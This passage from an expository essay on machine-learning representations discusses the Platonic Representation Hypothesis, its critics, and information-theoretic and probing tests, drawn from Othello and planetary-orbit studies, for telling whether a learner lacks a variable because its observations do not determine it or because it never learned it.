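The PMI is 1 if two events occur together twice as often as chance would predict, and 0 if they are unrelated. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such a network learns representations whose similarity equals the PMI of the observations, up to a constant. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, then two images have the same PMI as the events they show, and so do their captions, so a network trained on images and one trained on captions will learn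 the same similarities.

The argument fails if different events share a caption. Suppose huskies and poodles are equally common, and that huskies appear with snow 1.5 times as often as chance would predict and poodles half as often. From images, a learner gets a PMI with snow of 0.58 for huskies and −1 for poodles. If every caption says "dog", dogs appear with snow as often as chance would predict, so a learner gets a PMI of 0 from the captions.

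Huh and colleagues accept this limit. They point out that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a picture cannot easily express a belief in free speech. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which the similarity between two models is capped by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

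A learner can work out roughly which colours are similar from text. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often they appear together in images and took others from language models. Both kinds of map roughly matched how people perceive similarities between colours, which fits what blind people know about red and orange. But a map of which colours are similar does not determine the colour of a particular banana, or let anyone recognise red on first seeing it. Similarly, Huh and colleagues note that children born blind who later gain sight cannot immediately recognise by sight a shape they know by touch, but quickly learn to do so.

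### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Later work has cast doubt on the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined how far the similarity scores could rise by chance. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, larger models can get higher scores on some measures even when there is no real relationship. The correction is to shuffle the pairs of inputs and compare the real score with the shuffled one. After this correction, measures of overall geometry mostly stopped rising with model size. Agreement about which items are neighbours still rose, but the distances between those neighbours did not match across models.

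*Back into Plato's Cave* found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so both models pick any other vehicle. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the fall. Agreement between text and images stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

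The tendency of more capable language models to be more similar to vision models has also weakened. When the same researchers measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer language models' similarity to vision models no longer increased with their scores. The trend partly held on tests closer to predicting text.

To test whether the captions had simply left out too much, the researchers generated captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of images. Longer captions helped at first, but the benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full pattern of similarities across all the images, agreement between language and vision models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Language models reading the same captions agreed closely with one another, even about differences within a category. The researchers concluded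 that the gap remains because the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently, though each represents it consistently.

This conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. A longer caption may still omit details that a vision model relies on, and even 500 words can leave out the exact curve of a dog's ear. If the captions always omit the same details, language models will agree closely with one another but still lack information that the images contain. A levelling-off could therefore reflect these omissions as well as a difference in organisation.

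Two networks can also organise information differently when neither is missing any. If one gives more weight to a car's pose than to its make and the other does the opposite, the same car will have different neighbours in each, even if both networks determine pose and make exactly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on which similarity criteria they meet, and that this depends partly on their training. It shows that even for a simple linear network, the training procedure can determine whether distances agree between runs. Two models can therefore contain the same information and still have a low similarity score.

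### A shared world or shared human data?

Critics can accept that models agree on broad categories and still deny that this agreement reveals the structure of the world. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose which to put online. They photograph dogs far more often than soil bacteria, and at a scale and from angles that suit human eyes. *Back into Plato's Cave* notes that broad agreement is expected when models train on overlapping internet data. Alexei Efros, one of the researchers behind that paper, criticizes the hypothesis in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), where he says that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design.

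Researchers' choices may add to the agreement between representations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for systems that reason like people, and that most use similar hardware. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations.

The best reply is that human selection explains which things appear in the data better than how those things are related. Photographers choose to photograph dogs and snow, but their choices don't make huskies live in colder places than poodles. Quanta Magazine describes a similar argument that the hypothesis's supporters considered, that models trained on the same data might agree because they have all learned its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different data sets is better evidence that they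 have learned something about the world, and agreement between text models and image models is better still, because a quirk of cameras is unlikely to appear in sentences.

This reply rules out quirks of a single medium, but not quirks that come from people. If photographers and writers both pay more attention to faces than to elbows, models of either medium will represent faces in more detail. Human attention would then be part of what photographs and text have in common. The colour maps have the same weakness. Cameras imitate the three human cone types, and people with those cones invented the colour words, so the two maps could agree on a structure that a bird with four cone types would not share.

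It would be more informative to find agreement with models of data that people did not select or tailor to their senses. There is little evidence on this, and it suggests less convergence. Huh and colleagues note that robotics does not yet have a standard way to represent the state of the world. *Back into Plato's Cave* cites work in which networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes matched language models less well, unless researchers carefully selected which parts of the representations to compare. But shapes contain less of what text describes than photographs do, so missing information could again explain the weaker match.

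## How can an undetermined variable be told apart from an unnatural or unlearned one?

If a researcher finds no sign that a learner has a variable Z, five tests can narrow down the cause, which agreement scores like those for text and image models will not explain. The tests start with the learner's observations and leave its internal states until last, because a failed search of those states means little until we know whether the observations determine Z.

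### Searching for indistinguishable pairs

The researcher first looks for two states of the world that differ in Z but give the learner the same observations. If such pairs are common, the observations do not determine Z, and no change in training will help.

H(Z|S) is an average over situations, so it matters how common the ambiguous ones are. Suppose Z is a fair bit, and the observations fit both of its values equally well in a fraction q of situations and reveal it in the rest. Then H(Z|S) is q bits. If q is 1%, we would still say that the observations determine Z, but if q is 60%, even the best guess is wrong 30% of the time.

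The search has to let all the other variables vary. An engineer who flips L while holding N1 fixed will never find an indistinguishable pair for sensor C, because the two states in each pair differ in both bits. If the learner can act, the states must also stay indistinguishable whatever actions it takes.

A search that finds no pairs is weaker evidence. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so a collection will contain no exact pairs even if Z has no effect on the photographs. The absence of pairs is conclusive only if the researcher knows the sensor map and can check every state.

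### Decoding the variable from the raw observations

The second test is to train a decoder to predict Z from the learner's raw observations, using true labels, and then try it on new cases. The decoder should not use the learner's internal states, because the learner may have discarded information that its observations contained.

If a decoder trained on labelled examples can predict Z from S on new cases, then S contains information about Z, and Fano's inequality converts the decoder's accuracy into an upper limit on H(Z|S). Gamella and colleagues made this check with labelled images before testing methods that learn without labels. Failure is inconclusive because the decoder may be too simple or have too few labels.

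A decoder can also succeed by using a correlated variable. If a laboratory heats the painted container only in the afternoon, a decoder could predict the temperature from the shadows in each photograph. Within this data set the photographs do carry information about the temperature, but they would not if someone heated the container at random times. The new cases should therefore include some in which the correlation does not hold.

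Where that is impossible, the researcher can at least measure how well a shortcut scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing scores with a *floor*, the best score that a restricted set of inputs allows. In this example, the floor could be the best score from the time of day alone. If a decoder that uses the whole photograph scores no higher, its score is no evidence that the photograph contains any other information about temperature. A floor only accounts for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

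### When information is present but nobody can extract it

A decoder may fail even when the observations determine Z exactly, as with public-key encryption. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an opponent's intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but may be useless to anyone with limited computing power.

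Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of models that an observer is able to use, such as all linear models. Each model f takes an observation s and assigns a probability f[s](z) to each value z. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the *predictive conditional V-entropy*:

H_V(Z|S) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[S](Z) that any model f in V can achieve

H_V(Z) is the same quantity when the observer receives no observation. The *V-information* is the improvement that the observation allows:

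I_V(S → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|S)

If V contains every possible model, these are the ordinary conditional entropy and mutual information. With a smaller V, the remaining uncertainty can only stay the same or rise.

Suppose a learner has sensor C, which reads L XOR N1, and a second sensor that reads N1. Together the readings determine L. A linear model converts a weighted sum of the two readings into a probability. But neither reading alone is related to L, so the best linear model ignores both and always gives L a 50% chance of being 1. The readings have 1 bit of mutual information with L, but 0 bits of V-information about L for linear models.

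With the product of the two readings as a third input, a linear model can recover L, since L = C + N1 − 2 × C × N1, and the V-information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information stays the same, because the product is a function of the original readings. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts a message or a neural network learns useful features.

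This makes it hard for any learner with limited computing power to tell an undetermined variable from an unlearned one. A ciphertext made with public-key encryption determines the message, while one made with a one-time pad does not. But for someone without the secret key, H_V is equally high in both cases for every V that anyone can run in practice, so a learner restricted to V will fail equally on both, as will every decoder. Only someone who knows how the ciphertext was made can tell the two cases apart.

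The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A better algorithm or more computing power could make a determined variable usable, but an undetermined variable requires new observations. When a decoder fails, the researcher should report which decoders they tried and how many labels they used, instead of saying the information is absent.

### Changing the sensors and the training separately

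The third test compares the original learner with one trained with an added sensor but the same objective, architecture and number of situations. As a control, the researcher can train another copy with an extra sensor irrelevant to Z.

If the learner acquires Z only with the relevant sensor, the original observations were part of the problem, but they may still have determined Z. A second view can help a learner pick out a variable that its first view already determined, as it did for the learner with four arbitrary symbols.

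The researcher then keeps the original sensors and varies the objective, the architecture and the amount of training. If any version learns Z, and not just something correlated with it, the original observations contained the necessary information.

An experiment with Othello shows that the training objective can affect what a model learns. In this board game, players turn over each other's discs, and the sequence of moves determines the whole board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer trained on these sequences with a *myopic* one, whose training does not reward it for computing information at one move that would help it predict later moves. The myopic model represented the board much less well. However, its training was also less stable and it predicted moves less accurately, so the board being less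 useful to it may not explain the whole difference.

### Testing naturalness with independent measurements

A further test is needed to show whether Z is worth having as a concept, since the first three do not. The researcher measures the reference observables X1 and X2 with instruments that do not depend on the learner's sensors, then estimates Z's mediation and redundancy errors. Small errors count in favour of Z only if a constant would do much worse. Large errors count against Z only as a concept for X1 and X2, not for other observables.

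Redundancy is easier to establish than mediation. Two decoders are enough to show redundancy, one that recovers Z from X1 and one that recovers it from X2. Mediation requires that X1 does not help predict X2 once Z is known. Showing that X1 does help can refute mediation, but repeated failures to show this might only mean that the models were too weak.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate directly when the observables are large. Xu and colleagues point out that one common estimator cannot return a value above the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once. With 1,024 examples, it never gives more than 10 bits, however much information the two regions share.

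Researchers without a candidate for Z can search for one. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests looking in a data set for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. L, X1 and X2 are an example. This search finds a latent that is natural in the weaker, stochastic sense, so researchers still need to check whether each region determines it.

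### Probing the learner's internal states

The last test is to train a probe on the learner's internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this test on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves. Nonlinear probes recovered the board from the model's internal states, but the probes might have computed the board themselves. Researchers then edited the board in those internal states, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, which is much better evidence that the model used the board.

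Linear probes recovered the board too, but only when the labels marked each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Black or white is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute XOR. A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the model had no good representation of the board. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses V-information to make the same point, that a network's internal states can contain a lot of information about a variable but very little that a linear model can use.

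A low probe score may also mean that the observations contained little information about the variable. Garg compares each score with a *ceiling*, the best score that the learner's full input allows. In his experiment, transformers combined the results of several simulated studies of the same effect. To weight the studies correctly, the transformers had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies. The probe explained 0.64 of the variance in this quantity, but only 0.34 when Garg switched to data with relatively more sampling noise.

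The probe's score fell because the ceiling fell from 0.76 to 0.40, not because the model's representation got worse. The probe recovered 84% of what was possible before the change and 85% after it. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because he had designed the simulation. With real data, the ceiling has to be estimated with a decoder trained on the raw observations. If that decoder is too weak, the estimate will be too low, and the learner will seem to have kept more of the information than it did.

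A probe trained on labels can find only the categories that the labels define. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) instead trained a probe only on whether each phrase was a named entity, and let it sort the phrases into up to 32 groups. With ELMo, an early language model, names of people formed a clear group. With BERT, another early model, they were mixed with names of places and nationalities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the standard categories, the groups from BERT scored 0.48. A probe trained on BERT with the full labels scored 0.87, so BERT had much of the information needed to separate these categories, even though it did not naturally group phrases that way.

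### A transformer that predicted orbits without applying Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance.

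To test whether the model relied on Newtonian mechanics, they created 100 small data sets in which the label was a simple function of the positions, velocities and masses. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each data set and compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. A model that relied on Newtonian mechanics should make similar predictions for orbits with similar positions, velocities and masses. This model often made different predictions for very similar cases and similar predictions for very different ones.

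Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict gravitational force. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

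This comparison shows that the true state is enough to recover the law, but the transformer received only positions. We therefore need to check whether the positions determine each quantity:

| Quantity | Do the positions determine it? |
|---|---|
| Direction of the force on a planet | Yes, because it points to the star |
| Strength of the force relative to its maximum on that orbit | Yes, because it depends only on the distance to the star |
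| Absolute strength of the force | No, because planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000 and hardly affect their orbits |
| Absolute strength, given the force at one moment | Yes, because the inverse-square law gives the force at every other moment |

The test in our solar system used forces relative to their maximum, which the positions were enough to determine. The formula search used absolute forces, but the training data included the force at two moments for each orbit in the test. Those labels and the positions together determined the answer, although the model had to connect them.

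Rounding the positions does not change this conclusion. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In one week, the Sun's gravity shifts the Earth only about one bin from where the previous week's motion would have taken it, so three weekly positions are not enough to measure its acceleration. But a single position gives the Earth's distance from the Sun to within about 1%, and the force can be calculated from that distance.

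The researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The distances of the two bodies from their centre of mass give the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The positions therefore determine both masses, except perhaps for the widest and slowest orbits. The resulting formula was still wrong. Its force fell exponentially with distance and did not depend on the second mass, so missing information is not a good explanation for the failure. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravitation from orbital data.

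### Was the problem the model's design?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues argue that part of the problem was how positions were given to the model. Positions were divided into bins, each with its own arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. In the released model, they found that a linear probe explained only 86% of the variance in the coordinates the symbols represented. The symbols determined the positions almost exactly, but the model had not fully learned which positions they represented.

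They then trained transformers directly on the coordinates of simulated planets, adding noise during training to make long predictions more stable. They also varied how many earlier positions the model could use. The table shows the approximate share of variance that linear probes explained:

| Earlier positions available | Force | Size and shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
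| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

Given 100 positions, the model represented the planet's elliptical orbit, much as Kepler did, but given only two, it represented the force. Giving the model less information improved its representation of force, so a lack of information cannot have been the original obstacle. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so even one position determined the planet's acceleration.

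The model with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues think it had missed the underlying mechanism and would do worse in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. The ellipse was the more useful description for the task the model was trained on. They also simplified the original data, and they acknowledge that a researcher must know what to look for to use a probe.

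A learner can also have a concept but fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying these numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the force at the other moments poorly. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test can fail to detect a concept that a model has.

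Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where the moves determine the board exactly. Their models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. After further training, though, their transformer could tell which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. A model can therefore partly learn a variable, and a single test may exaggerate what it has learned or what it has missed.

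### The procedure in the two-region example

Suppose four learners show no sign of L. Three have sensors A, B and C, and the fourth has sensor C and another sensor that reads N1:

| Sensors | Values of L that fit each reading | Accuracy of the best decoder | Why L might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | 100% | Unlearned, or the probe failed |
| B | Both | 50% | Undetermined |
| C | Both | 50% | Undetermined |
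| C and N1 | One | 100% | Unlearned, or the probe failed |

Independent measurements of the two regions would show that L is natural and N1 is not, whichever sensors the learner has.

Adding the sensor for N1 to sensor C makes L recoverable, but adding a sensor that reads an unrelated coin would leave the decoder at 50%.

However, the third test could miss this. If the learner's objective is to predict its own next readings, representing L does not help, even with the extra sensor, because both sensors produce independent fair bits. If its objective is to predict region 2, L is useful, but sensor C alone does not reveal it. The learner will acquire L only if the researcher changes both the sensors and the objective. A researcher who changed one at a time would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The decoder avoids this problem because it does not depend on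 the learner's objective.

### Who supplies the labels and chooses the observables?

The labels have to come from a simulation or from someone with better sensors than the learner. If nobody can measure Z, researchers cannot train the decoder or measure how natural Z is. Errors in the labels also limit what a decoder can show. If 10% of the labels for a fair bit are wrong at random, even a perfect decoder will agree with only 90% of them. Taken at face value, that accuracy is consistent with up to 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty, even if the observations determine the bit exactly.

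Labels from someone who sees only what the learner sees are more misleading. If a family labels recordings of a woman's calls by whether she seems well, a decoder may match their labels almost perfectly. This would show that the recordings determine the family's impression, but not that they determine whether she is well.

Whether a variable counts as natural can also depend on the choice of reference observables. In the planetary simulations, suppose X1 and X2 are two long stretches of one planet's orbit. Each determines the ellipse and the planet's timing, which account for everything the stretches share. If X1 and X2 are instead the orbits of two planets around the same star, the ellipses differ, and the orbits share only the star's GM, which each orbit determines. The natural latent therefore includes Kepler's ellipse in the first case and is GM, a quantity from Newton's theory, in the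 second. Neither choice is wrong, so a researcher should report whether the variable counts as natural under each of several reasonable choices.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable pairs are common, and Z has small mediation and redundancy errors | Undetermined but natural. The learner needs new observations. |
| Indistinguishable pairs are common, and Z has large errors | Undetermined, and unnatural over these observables. Either could explain why the learner lacks Z. |
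| A decoder succeeds on the raw observations, Z has small errors, and the learner fails several kinds of probe and behavioural test | Probably unlearned. This is more certain if another learner acquires Z from the same observations. |
| A decoder succeeds, but Z has large errors | Determined, but unnatural over these observables. The learner may be right to ignore Z. |
| A probe fails, but the learner's behaviour depends on Z even when correlated variables do not change | The learner has Z, and the probe missed it. |
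| A decoder succeeds only while a correlated variable is available | Open. The observations may determine only the correlated variable. |
| The search finds no indistinguishable pairs, but every decoder fails | Open. Z may be undetermined, or too hard to extract. |
| An added sensor helps, but nobody has tested the original observations | Open. The sensor may have supplied missing information or made Z easier to pick out. |
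| Z is natural over some reasonable reference observables but not others | Naturalness is open, but the observations may still clearly determine Z or fail to. |
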